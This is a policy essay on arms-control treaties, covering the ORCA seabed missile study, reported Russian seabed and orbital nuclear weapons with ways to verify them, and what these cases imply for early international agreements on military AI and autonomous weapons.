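By the late 1970s Soviet warheads were becoming accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. The Air Force wanted a safer place to base its next missile, the MX, which weighed 95 tons and carried ten warheads. The U.S. Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) describes thirty possibilities, including airships, trains and barges. One of them, ORCA, would have put missiles on the ocean floor.

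Under ORCA, a paper study, each missile would have sat in a capsule anchored to the coastal seabed, silent and switched off until a sonar signal activated it. The capsule would then have floated to the surface and thrown off its top, and the missile would have fired. The study was apparently slight, since the description takes up two pages, including the artist's drawing, and specifies no depth.

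ORCA's missiles would have needed no crew and could have waited for months, while submarines have to return to port. The reviewers rated ORCA's cost as low compared with that of their preferred plan, which would have moved the missiles among 4,600 shelters on land. They also thought ORCA would have little effect on the public or the environment.

But a missile anchored to the seabed is much easier to keep track of than a submarine. For another scheme, the reviewers considered a coastal patrol zone of half a million square miles, or about 1.3 million square kilometers. Suppose the Air Force had scattered ORCA capsules over the same area. A ship moving at five knots, with a sonar that covers a strip one kilometer wide, can search about 220 square kilometers a day. The whole zone would take:

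1,300,000 ÷ 220 ≈ 5,900 ship-days

Sixteen ships could finish the search in about a year. They would miss some capsules and mistake some rocks for capsules, and the United States could add decoys. But a capsule, once found, would still be there months later, whereas a submarine would be gone within hours. There would also be about a million square miles of ocean for each Trident submarine on patrol.

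Shallow water was dangerous for another reason. Nuclear explosions in the deep ocean beside a continental shelf could violently churn the water above the shelf, so a few warheads might wreck everything on it. Engineers called this the Van Dorn effect. The U.S. Department of Defense cited it as an argument against small submarines near the coast but left it out of the entry on ORCA, whose capsules could not have moved away.

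Getting an order to the missile would have been harder too. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submarine trails an antenna near the surface. ORCA would have depended on sound, which takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometers through water, and the transmitter would have had to survive the Soviet attack. A cable from shore would have been faster and let technicians check the missile, but an enemy who found the cable could have cut it or followed it to the capsule.

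Nobody could have checked a missile that had no cable without risking its secrecy, so the reviewers called the system "intrinsically unreliable". If each missile had a 2 percent chance of breaking down in any month, 78 percent would still work after a year (0.98¹²) and 48 percent after three years (0.98³⁶). Commanders would not know which ones had failed. They could raise the capsules for servicing, but each visit by a ship might give away a position. Technicians on a submarine, by contrast, work beside their missiles and can repair many faults at sea.

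Finally, an enemy could have tampered with an unguarded missile or stolen it. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from nearly 5,000 meters down, and ORCA's capsules would have been in far shallower water. A submarine, by contrast, has a crew to protect its missiles and can leave if somebody approaches.

### Whether the treaty stopped ORCA

Nine years after the Seabed Treaty was signed, the U.S. Department of Defense used eleven criteria to judge thirty schemes for protecting the country's missiles. One criterion was consistency with arms control treaties. The reviewers found two major faults in ORCA, a seabed scheme, and the first they discussed was that it would violate the Seabed Treaty.

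Two other sea-based schemes help to show how much this mattered, since the Seabed Treaty did not forbid either.

| Scheme | Where the missile waits | Major faults | Major advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | In a capsule anchored to the coastal seabed | No way to check it without revealing its position; violates the Seabed Treaty | Months of endurance; low cost; little effect on the public or the environment |
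| Hydra | Floating upright after a ship or submarine drops it | Enemies could follow, destroy or steal it; needs warning of an attack; false alarms and recovery at sea | Little effect on the environment |
| SUM | In capsules outside a small submarine near the coast | Same weaknesses as Trident and probably worse; unproven technology; not ready until the 1990s | Coastal bases away from the public; little effect on the environment |

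Hydra had by then become a proposal for a nuclear missile. The Pentagon rejected both it and SUM on military grounds. Both had another chance in 1981, when the Townes committee advised the Reagan administration on where to put the MX. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* reports that they attracted press attention during that review, but neither was chosen. The MX eventually went into existing silos on land. Without the treaty, ORCA might have been reconsidered too, but it would probably have been rejected for similar reasons.

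The treaty also exempted the strip within twelve nautical miles of the American shore, an option for the Pentagon that the reviewers do not discuss. The coast of the 48 contiguous states is about 5,000 miles long, so the strip covers roughly 69,000 square miles, about a seventh of the area in the search example. It would have been a crowded place to hide missiles. Until 1988 the United States also claimed only three miles of territorial sea, so Soviet ships could legally have searched the outer nine. Even so, if the Air Force had badly wanted ORCA, it would presumably have examined a legal version before giving up.

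The review's date is another reason for caution. The government chose the land shelters in September 1979, and the Pentagon published its summary in December 1980 to explain that choice. Officials defending a decision have a strong reason to list every objection to the alternatives. The reviewers cited the Outer Space Treaty against a scheme to launch warheads into orbit on warning, and they cited even the unratified SALT II against a force of small missile-carrying aircraft.

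Congress's own analysts were more dismissive. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 study *MX Missile Basing*, concludes that the Seabed Treaty did not rule out any attractive way to base the MX. The analysts considered silos in the seabed and platforms that would crawl along it. They thought remote sensors could detect the crawlers, which would be too slow to escape a barrage of warheads aimed at their last known positions. The chapter is inconsistent about whether such bases were technically feasible, and it does not discuss capsules like ORCA's. Still, the analysts had no shelter plan to defend, and they reached much the same conclusion.

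The treaty may have kept ORCA from being studied more closely, but there is no sign that it ended or prevented a program. On the American side, this is among the clearest cases of codified disinterest in a weapon under the three treaties.

### Skif

Russia may now be interested in seabed missiles again. In May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia was working on a secret project to station nuclear missiles on the seabed, several hundred meters down, and activate them remotely. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026), the broadcasters cited Western intelligence sources and had studied satellite images and Russian scientific databases. They said NATO called the missile Skif, the Russian word for Scythian, and described it as a version of the Sineva, which Russian submarines carry. Its range was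 reportedly up to several thousand kilometers.

The broadcasters also identified two vessels that might be used in the project, though both could do other work. The *Zvezdochka*, a 96-meter ship based at Severodvinsk on the White Sea, can move heavy loads in icy water with its cranes and ramps. The other vessel is a special submarine, the *Sarov*. NATO and the Russian defense ministry declined to comment, and the Russian embassy in Berlin said it knew nothing about the matter.

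The best-known Russian statement about Skif is limited evidence that the missile was in service. In November 2017 Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of Russia's Aerospace Forces who had become a senior legislator, said that Skif missiles on the ocean bottom were part of the country's arsenal. TASS's *Hypersonic and bottom-based missiles make part of Russian troops’ arsenal* (2017) shows that he put at least two unfinished weapons on the same list: the Sarmat missile, which had not yet had its first ejection test, and the Tsirkon, which was still in trials. TASS described Skif itself as a project to develop a container for launching ballistic missiles from great depth.

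It is reasonably well established that Russia has worked on such a container. The broadcasters' report that the first tests took place several years ago is plausible but relies on unnamed sources. There is no public proof that an armed missile is on the seabed today.

Such a missile might be legal, since the broadcasters said the project would use Russian waters. In *Rusi žele nuklearne rakete na dnu mora*, Sulimanec (2026) interviewed Helge Adrians, a German naval officer, who described containers that crews would lower to the bottom in the Russian Arctic. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs had warned that Moscow's reading of the law of the sea would let it put weapons under wide areas such as the Sea of Okhotsk. TIME listed parts of the White Sea among the waters whose status the negotiators had left unresolved.

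Adrians told the broadcasters that seabed missiles would be very hard to destroy and would save submarines and their crews. The argument is stronger for missiles near Russia's own coast than for ORCA. Russia could patrol the area, run cables to the missiles and raise them for repairs with less risk of enemy interference. It also seems to be investing in sensors to guard such waters. Fakti reports that Russia spent more than ten years buying Western technology for Harmony, an underwater surveillance system in the Arctic meant to protect its nuclear weapons.

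If the reports are right, the Seabed Treaty has not stopped the most serious seabed missile project yet. It may not have affected the choice of location either, since Russia has good military reasons to keep these missiles near its own coast. The treaty still forbids Russia to place them on the seabed in international waters off the American coast, from which they could strike within minutes, but Russia can already legally station missile submarines there.

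## Russia's reported nuclear anti-satellite weapon

Since February 2024, the United States has accused Russia of developing an orbital nuclear weapon to attack satellites. Keeping such a weapon in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty, whereas keeping missiles on the seabed near Russia's own coast would probably not break any treaty. If the accusation is true, this is a rare chance to see whether such a ban holds when a major power wants the banned weapon.

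### The accusation and the denials

On February 14, 2024, Mike Turner, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, pressed President Joe Biden to declassify information about a "serious national security threat". The next day, White House spokesman John Kirby said it was "related to an anti-satellite weapon that Russia is developing", according to the Arms Control Association. He said Russia had not deployed the weapon and that it would violate the Outer Space Treaty. *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (Piotrowski 2024) reports that the White House also ruled out a new fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). Officials later confirmed that the weapon was nuclear, according to The Space Review's *Russian research on space nukes and alternative counterspace weapons (part 1)*. Biden said there was no evidence that Moscow had decided to go ahead.

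Later American statements vary in tone. In July 2024 Lieutenant General Jeff Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the Pentagon had tracked the Russian effort "for almost a decade" and thought Russia was "getting close", MeriTalk reported. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said only that the Russians were "thinking about" putting such a weapon in orbit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026). In October 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency repeated that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). None of these officials said that Russia had decided to launch, and the evidence behind their statements remains secret.

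On November 23, 2026, the German outlets WDR, NDR and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that a satellite called Sputnik-S, with a nuclear warhead aboard, had stood ready near Moscow for several years, according to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026). They also said that intelligence agencies had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days, and that the German military's Space Command thought it could reach orbit as early as December. Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026) describes the same reports as saying that Russia was planning a launch before the end of the year, which is a stronger claim than that it could launch. The German government would not confirm the reports but said it took them "very seriously" and warned against excessive nervousness, according to the Märkische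 Oderzeitung's *Nach Medienberichten* (2026).

Russia denies all the allegations. President Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that Russia was "categorically against" placing nuclear weapons in space. Kimball (2024), in *Keeping Outer Space Nuclear Weapons Free*, called this a "nondenial denial", and Putin's statement did address only placing such weapons in space, not developing them. In November 2026 the Russian embassy in Berlin dismissed the German reports as part of a propaganda campaign, and Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they were hardly worth taking seriously.

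### Cosmos 2553

The public case rests heavily on one satellite, Cosmos 2553. Russia launched it in February 2022, shortly before invading Ukraine, into a nearly circular orbit about 2,000 kilometers up. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, described a Russian satellite of concern without naming it. She said no other spacecraft used its region of space, and outside observers quickly identified it as Cosmos 2553, according to *FAQ* (Samson, Walton and Brett, 2025).

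Russian officials said Cosmos 2553 was meant to test equipment under radiation. Stewart replied that the radiation at that height, though stronger than in most low orbits, was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) puts the dose at about 0.7 kilorads a week, so a part that fails at 10 kilorads would last roughly 14 weeks. A laboratory can deliver 10 kilorads in an afternoon. Stewart's objection is therefore reasonable, but it isn't decisive, because an engineer might still want to see how a whole system behaves in orbit. Danagoulian reports a different official purpose, radar surveillance, and some outside experts also suspected that remote sensing was the main mission, though one satellite could do both jobs.

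American officials have said they fear that Cosmos 2553 is a test platform for parts of the weapon. They infer this from its orbit and from whatever secret intelligence they hold. Cole (2026) reports in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told *Newsweek* that the United States eventually acknowledged there was nothing nuclear aboard. The two claims are compatible, because most parts of such a weapon contain no nuclear material. Reuters has reported that the satellite may have failed in late 2024. Podvig also said Sputnik-S was already known, since earlier reports had described it as the delayed second satellite of a pair.

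### Why Russia might want a nuclear weapon in orbit

An ordinary anti-satellite missile destroys one satellite at a time. Starlink, the internet network run by the American company SpaceX, had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber 2026). Russia could shoot down dozens of them without much effect on the service, which Ukraine has used on the battlefield. Russian diplomats have told a UN committee that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure" may become a legitimate target. PBS has reported that intelligence agencies suspect Russia of developing a separate weapon against Starlink, though Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation doesn't believe it.

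One nuclear explosion might disable nearly all of these satellites. In *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026) modeled a one-megaton blast 500 kilometers above the South Atlantic. The initial X-rays disabled only 2.9 percent of the roughly 13,300 satellites in the model. Trapped electrons, the main cause of damage after Starfish Prime, raised the losses to 25 percent after a day, 78 percent after three days and 98 percent after a week. Smaller bombs are much less certain to work. A ten-kiloton blast disabled between 19 and 92 percent of the satellites within a year, depending on how much radiation they could withstand.

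A Russian planner would have to treat these figures cautiously. Huber notes that the effects of trapped radiation are hard to predict, and experts cited in the German reports expected only about a third of low-orbit satellites to be lost in the first hours or days. A commander who wanted to disable Starlink before an attack might find most of it still working the next day.

Russia would lose satellites too, but its armed forces rely on them less than Western forces do. In July 2024 Pentagon officials attributed the program to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. FPRI (2026) adds that Soviet and Russian planners have long regarded attacks on American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. But William Alberque, a former head of NATO's nuclear non-proliferation center, said that China would probably lose its satellites as well. That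 would put Moscow's relationship with its most important partner at considerable risk.

None of this explains why Russia would keep the weapon in orbit. Kimball observes that any country with nuclear-armed ballistic missiles could explode a warhead in space, and Podvig thinks keeping one in orbit is "not the best way to do it". A missile from Russia could reach the South Atlantic in about half an hour, while a satellite could strike there only when its orbit took it there. Location matters because, as Petersen and colleagues found, a blast near the magnetic equator over parts of the Indian Ocean or Indonesia would create no lasting radiation belt.

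An orbiting weapon does have some advantages. Huber suggests it could appeal to a government facing effective missile defenses, particularly ones based in space, such as the interceptors planned for Golden Dome. It would also give almost no warning, whereas American satellites would detect a missile launch, which Washington might take for the start of a nuclear attack. And it could serve as a threat in peacetime, which Spurgeon Keeny thought the drafters of Article IV had wanted to prevent. Some Pentagon officials wanted to keep the same option open in 1963.

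### Which act would break the ban

Russia would break Article IV by placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, even if the weapon was unarmed and Russia never meant to use it. McNamara excused FOBS by arguing that it made only a partial orbit, but that argument would not apply to a satellite that stayed in orbit.

The Outer Space Treaty bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but allows every step before that, even storing the finished satellite near Moscow with the warhead installed. It also allows Russia to launch the satellite with a dummy warhead, or with a nuclear reactor that only supplies power. If Cosmos 2553 carried no nuclear weapon, it did not violate the ban, even if its only purpose was to prepare for a satellite that would carry one.

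Russia could also keep a nuclear anti-satellite missile on the ground, as the United States did with Program 437. Article IV prohibits placing such a weapon in orbit but allows a ground-based one, which may well be the better option. This limits how much the article could restrain Russia, even if Russia complied fully.

### The votes of 2024

On April 24, 2024, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Their draft had 65 co-sponsors. According to Samson and colleagues, it also called on states "not to develop" nuclear weapons designed for orbit, although the treaty allows their development. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favor, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft.

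Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called the draft politicized. He objected that it singled out weapons of mass destruction, which the treaty already banned from orbit, and ignored all other weapons in space. Russia had proposed an amendment to cover those too, but it failed. The veto is suspicious but does not prove that Russia planned to break the treaty, because a government that wanted only to continue a legal development program would also have had a reason to block the draft.

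In May Russia offered its own draft, co-sponsored by China, which called on states not to place any weapons in space. It received seven of the nine votes it needed, with seven against and one abstention. The United States, Britain and France voted against it. Kimball had noted that March that Washington had long been wary of binding limits that might restrict its missile defenses, including interceptors in orbit.

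There is reason to doubt both governments' positions. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian anti-satellite prototypes launched into low orbit in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Article IV permits these if they are not nuclear, but Russia opposed them in its own draft. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, says the United States has publicly acknowledged putting weapons in orbit.

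The General Assembly returned to the subject in December 2024 with a resolution from the United States, Japan and Argentina that urged states to comply with the Outer Space Treaty and not to develop nuclear weapons for space. It passed by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Russia voted against it. China, which had supported Russia's broader proposal, abstained again rather than join Russia in opposing the resolution.

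### How anyone would know

Kennedy's officials accepted a ban without inspection partly because they thought a few hidden bombs would make little difference. That reasoning fails for a weapon that could disable most low-orbit satellites with one explosion. Porteous points out that Rusk foresaw the problem in 1963, when he wrote that "unforeseen events might make it desirable to have additional assurance". The treaty provides very little assurance. Article X lets a government ask to observe another's launches, but the two must agree on the terms.

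Radars and telescopes can track a satellite but can't show what is inside it. A government would currently have to rely on spies and intercepted messages to learn whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. Russia can dismiss any accusation based on evidence that the accuser won't publish.

Danagoulian proposes a way to check a satellite in Cosmos 2553's orbit without its owner's help. High-energy protons from the natural radiation belt constantly strike anything at that height, and when they hit the uranium in a thermonuclear weapon, they knock out neutrons. He estimates an average of about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ neutrons an hour. An inspecting satellite four kilometers away, with a detector 30 centimeters square, would receive:

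1.5 × 10¹⁰ × 0.3² ÷ (4π × 4,000²) ≈ 6.7 neutrons an hour

The detector would register about 0.4 percent of them, or five in a little over a week. But other sources of neutrons would produce almost no false counts in that time, so even one detection would be significant, and the chance of at least one is 99 percent. Ten such satellites at one kilometer would need about an hour. Russian and American satellites have already approached other countries' spacecraft to within 4 to 12 kilometers without causing a serious crisis. But the method has not been tried in space, and Danagoulian's main calculation assumes the warhead is unshielded. The method also depends on the intense radiation around 2,000 kilometers, so a weapon in a lower orbit would be harder to detect.

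Huber considers a warhead hidden among the thousands of satellites in a network like Starlink. His inspectors would fire a weak beam of high-energy photons at each satellite and look for the neutrons that a warhead would give off in response. Checking all 7,852 satellites within five years would take 69 inspectors, with a 90 percent chance of finding a single warhead. Seventeen could check a random tenth. If a government had hidden five warheads, the chance of catching at least one would then be:

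1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.38

Most governments would hesitate to run a 38 percent risk of exposure. But the inspectors would have to approach and irradiate satellites belonging to others, so Huber assumes a negotiated agreement. He chose Starlink because Russia and China would want assurance about American satellites too, but Washington and SpaceX seem unlikely to agree to such inspections soon.

Officials and experts discussed these options in Geneva in May 2026. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) reports that few of them thought a formal inspection protocol was feasible. They gave most support to pooling national and commercial tracking data, although such data does not reveal what a satellite carries. Several concluded that inspectors would need to combine methods, including checks before launch,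 because no single method would be enough.

An inspection before launch would be much more valuable than one in orbit. American intelligence believes there would be virtually no effective way to counter the weapon once it was in orbit, according to Meduza. A government might be able to destroy the satellite, but it would have to attack a nuclear power's spacecraft to do so.

### Is the ban holding?

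The treaty bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, and there is no public evidence that Russia has put one in orbit. These events could still be read as the treaty failing its first real test, because it evidently did not remove Russia's interest in such a weapon or persuade it to stop development. If Kruse was right, Russia worked on the weapon for about a decade while a party to the treaty, and then voted twice against resolutions upholding the ban.

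On a more hopeful view, the treaty still makes the weapon harder to deploy. It let Kirby make a simple accusation on the second day of the affair, and it gave 167 governments a text to defend. Russia has also felt obliged to keep saying that it opposes nuclear weapons in space. Alberque thinks German officials spoke publicly about the threat to dissuade Moscow. If Sputnik-S really has been ready for several years, something has kept Russia from launching it.

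Russia may have held back from deploying the weapon for reasons other than the treaty. The apparent failure of Cosmos 2553 might have forced a redesign, or Russia might have worried about damaging its own satellites and China's. It might also be keeping the weapon in reserve for a crisis. Russia's respect for treaties is limited. In 2023 it withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which had never entered into force. It could leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice and then deploy the weapon legally, but it has remained a party. That suggests the treaty has some value to Russia, although a government planning a surprise deployment would be unlikely to give a year's notice.

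Podvig doubts that Russia is planning something nuclear in orbit. He calls the evidence "extremely thin" and says that even this description is generous. He has a good case on the public record, because the strongest claims come from unnamed officials and named officials have published no proof. But American officials in two administrations have said the program exists, and Russia's explanation of Cosmos 2553 is not very convincing. A development program seems more likely than not, though it is much less clear whether Russia has decided to deploy the weapon.

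The 60 days in the German reports end in early January 2027. A launch would not settle the matter by itself, because someone would still have to show what the satellite carried. If there is no launch by then, that would not clear Russia either, because the warning was about what Russia could do and gave no date.

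## What the record implies for early agreements on AI

If Russia did put a nuclear weapon in orbit, other governments could at least point to the exact rule it had broken. People who want early limits on artificial intelligence (AI) hope an agreement would provide at least that, and they usually hope for more. They argue that governments should agree now, before armies come to depend on the technology, much as they did with Antarctica and space. Their opponents answer that states give up only what they don't want, so an early agreement on AI won't restrain any of them.

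### Who makes each argument

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, draws the comparison directly in *AI Needs You* (2024), where she presents the Outer Space Treaty as an example of politicians steering a new technology toward peaceful ends. Others argue for early action without citing the treaty. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want governments to act before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue for haste because the companies building the most advanced models can change global security faster than governments can design rules.

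Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue against such agreements for the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank whose analysts draw on Colin Gray. They write that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. If they are right about that, Gray's paradox predicts a trivial agreement or none. But a treaty that binds nobody would hardly be disastrous, so anyone who fears a disaster must expect at least one side to keep its promises. That is a different and more serious objection than Gray's paradox.

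Two earlier papers took intermediate positions. In 2019 Matthijs Maas argued from nuclear history that shared norms and organized groups of experts can slow the spread of a weapon, though he doubted that promises to keep humans in control would prevent accidents. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth concluded in 2022 that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but narrower bans might work, depending partly on how useful each weapon was.

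In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) argues that secrecy is why governments so rarely restrict a technology before anyone has it. A state in the lead hides its work so that others can't copy it. But secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead, so by the time the leader learns that others are catching up, the technology is usually already emerging or deployed. Advance limits therefore appeal only to an unusually farsighted government that expects to lose its lead soon.

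Canfil's theory is discouraging for early agreements on AI. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in its effort to build its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under the theory, a government that believes this has little reason to accept limits now. However, one of Canfil's two case studies is deep-sea launch systems, and a simpler explanation for the American record there is that the Pentagon preferred submarines.

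### Promises about nuclear launch

The United States and China have already made one promise about AI and nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, the newspaper Dawn reported.

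Few people, if any, seem to have wanted the option the two leaders renounced. The United States had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. That policy is broader than the later joint statement, which covers only the decision itself. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says governments have found an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own "relatively easy to disavow", but adds that they still haven't formally committed to renouncing it. There is no public sign that any military service has fought for the option, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff fought for theirs in 1962 and 1969.

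Neither country could detect a breach either, because satellites can't photograph the software in a command bunker. The statement also still allows AI to interpret warning data, rank targets and recommend a response. Giving an officer eight minutes to accept or reject a machine's advice would satisfy the wording, even if officers in that position almost always accepted it. As a ban, the statement does little more than codify the two countries' disinterest in what it prohibits.

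Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, at least by Bessent's account. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Unlike the 2024 statement, this would cover conventional war. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

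The promise's scope depends on how "major" and "involved" are defined. A swarm of drones attacking a trench might not count as major, and a general who approved the whole campaign a week earlier could count as involved. Such words should be settled before anyone wants the weapon, as the argument over the Soviet fractional orbital missile (FOBS) shows. In that case, Robert McNamara read a "full orbit" requirement into a treaty that had none. Bessent also assured viewers that the promise had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries, which a critic would take as an admission that neither side had given anything up.

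### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

By midnight in Washington on the Friday of Bessent's interview, a UN conference in Geneva had failed to open negotiations on a treaty to limit weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The conference was reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

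The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the week. His newsletter is published by Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, but it records specific changes of wording. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and a new sentence implied that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law. On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about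 2 a.m. the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. A group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

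The selection effect would lead us to expect this. The weapons are well past paper studies. According to ABC News, activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, although no army has introduced them widely. The governments that objected are among the leaders in developing them. In 1969 the White House staff expected to overrule the Joint Chiefs on the seabed, but in Geneva the governments themselves objected. Many of the 98 states may have no such weapons to give up, like most parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

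Military value doesn't explain everything, though, because by the end of the week Russia was rejecting a text that hardly threatened any weapon. If existing law is adequate and Russia means to obey it, Russia should lose very little by agreeing to codify it. Russia may have worried more about where negotiations would lead, as Admiral Arleigh Burke did when he opposed demilitarizing Antarctica even though he had no use for it. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

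A binding rule would also be hard to check. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting, and an investigator examining burned wreckage may never find out which it did. The United States therefore had several reasons to accept a spoken promise in Shenzhen and resist a binding rule in Geneva. The promise was vague, covered only "major" actions, and bound one rival without giving 127 other governments a forum to discuss American weapons. Still, it is striking that the United States did both in one week and resisted the rule that might have affected weapons it was developing.

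In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can fairly cite that success, but the ban covered a narrow class of weapon that was easy to describe, whereas autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

### The Paris Call and the UN deadline

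The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026, asks companies and governments to take steps mostly related to testing AI models and sharing information about them, but it bans nothing. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) prints the full text and lists nine governments as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which isn't on the Dutch list.

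The missing signatories matter more than the exact count. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either.

The companies that signed promised to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models and to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" for the testing. This wording is a clear example of codified disinterest. The firmest promise is to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and use inside the company. The declaration sets no dates for these promises. Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it is too weak.

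Outsiders could see at least some breaches. The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, so anyone can check in a year whether the repository exists and what is in it. But the companies will probably decide what counts as sensitive. Outsiders cannot easily check a shutdown mechanism, and even its owner may not know how well it works until it is needed.

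Resolution 1884 of 1963 wasn't binding either, yet it led to a treaty. The comparison with the Paris Call is reasonable up to a point, since officials who have to classify incidents and compare test results may learn what a stricter agreement would need. But the resolution had two advantages that the Paris Call lacks. It named one forbidden act, and both of the countries able to commit that act had promised not to.

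Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to do so. He had also set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons, a deadline the Geneva conference had missed two days before.

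### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference from the Cold War cases is that armies already want AI. Governments gave up little by banning orbital and seabed missiles, largely because submarines and silos did the same job better. A government that gave up AI for finding targets or defending its networks would have no such alternative. It would have to use more people and accept slower decisions, while its rival might not.

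Space, Antarctica and the ocean floor are also places, and a treaty can define their boundaries, even if lawyers dispute exactly where they lie. AI is a general-purpose technology. A program that sorts medical images is related to one that sorts images of tanks, and often they differ only in their data and customer. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders feel less urgency about controlling information technologies because the harms are intangible and the uses varied and ambiguous, especially when control would mean giving up a national advantage. The case for a ban was much easier to understand after an explosion like Starfish Prime.

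Software is also harder to observe. A satellite can photograph a large data center but can't show whether the computers inside are training a targeting system or a translation service. Trackers have the same problem with the satellite Cosmos 2553. Inspectors could look more closely, but a government or company that showed them enough to prove compliance might also show them how to copy its model. The Joint Chiefs had a similar fear about letting inspectors near American listening devices on the seabed.

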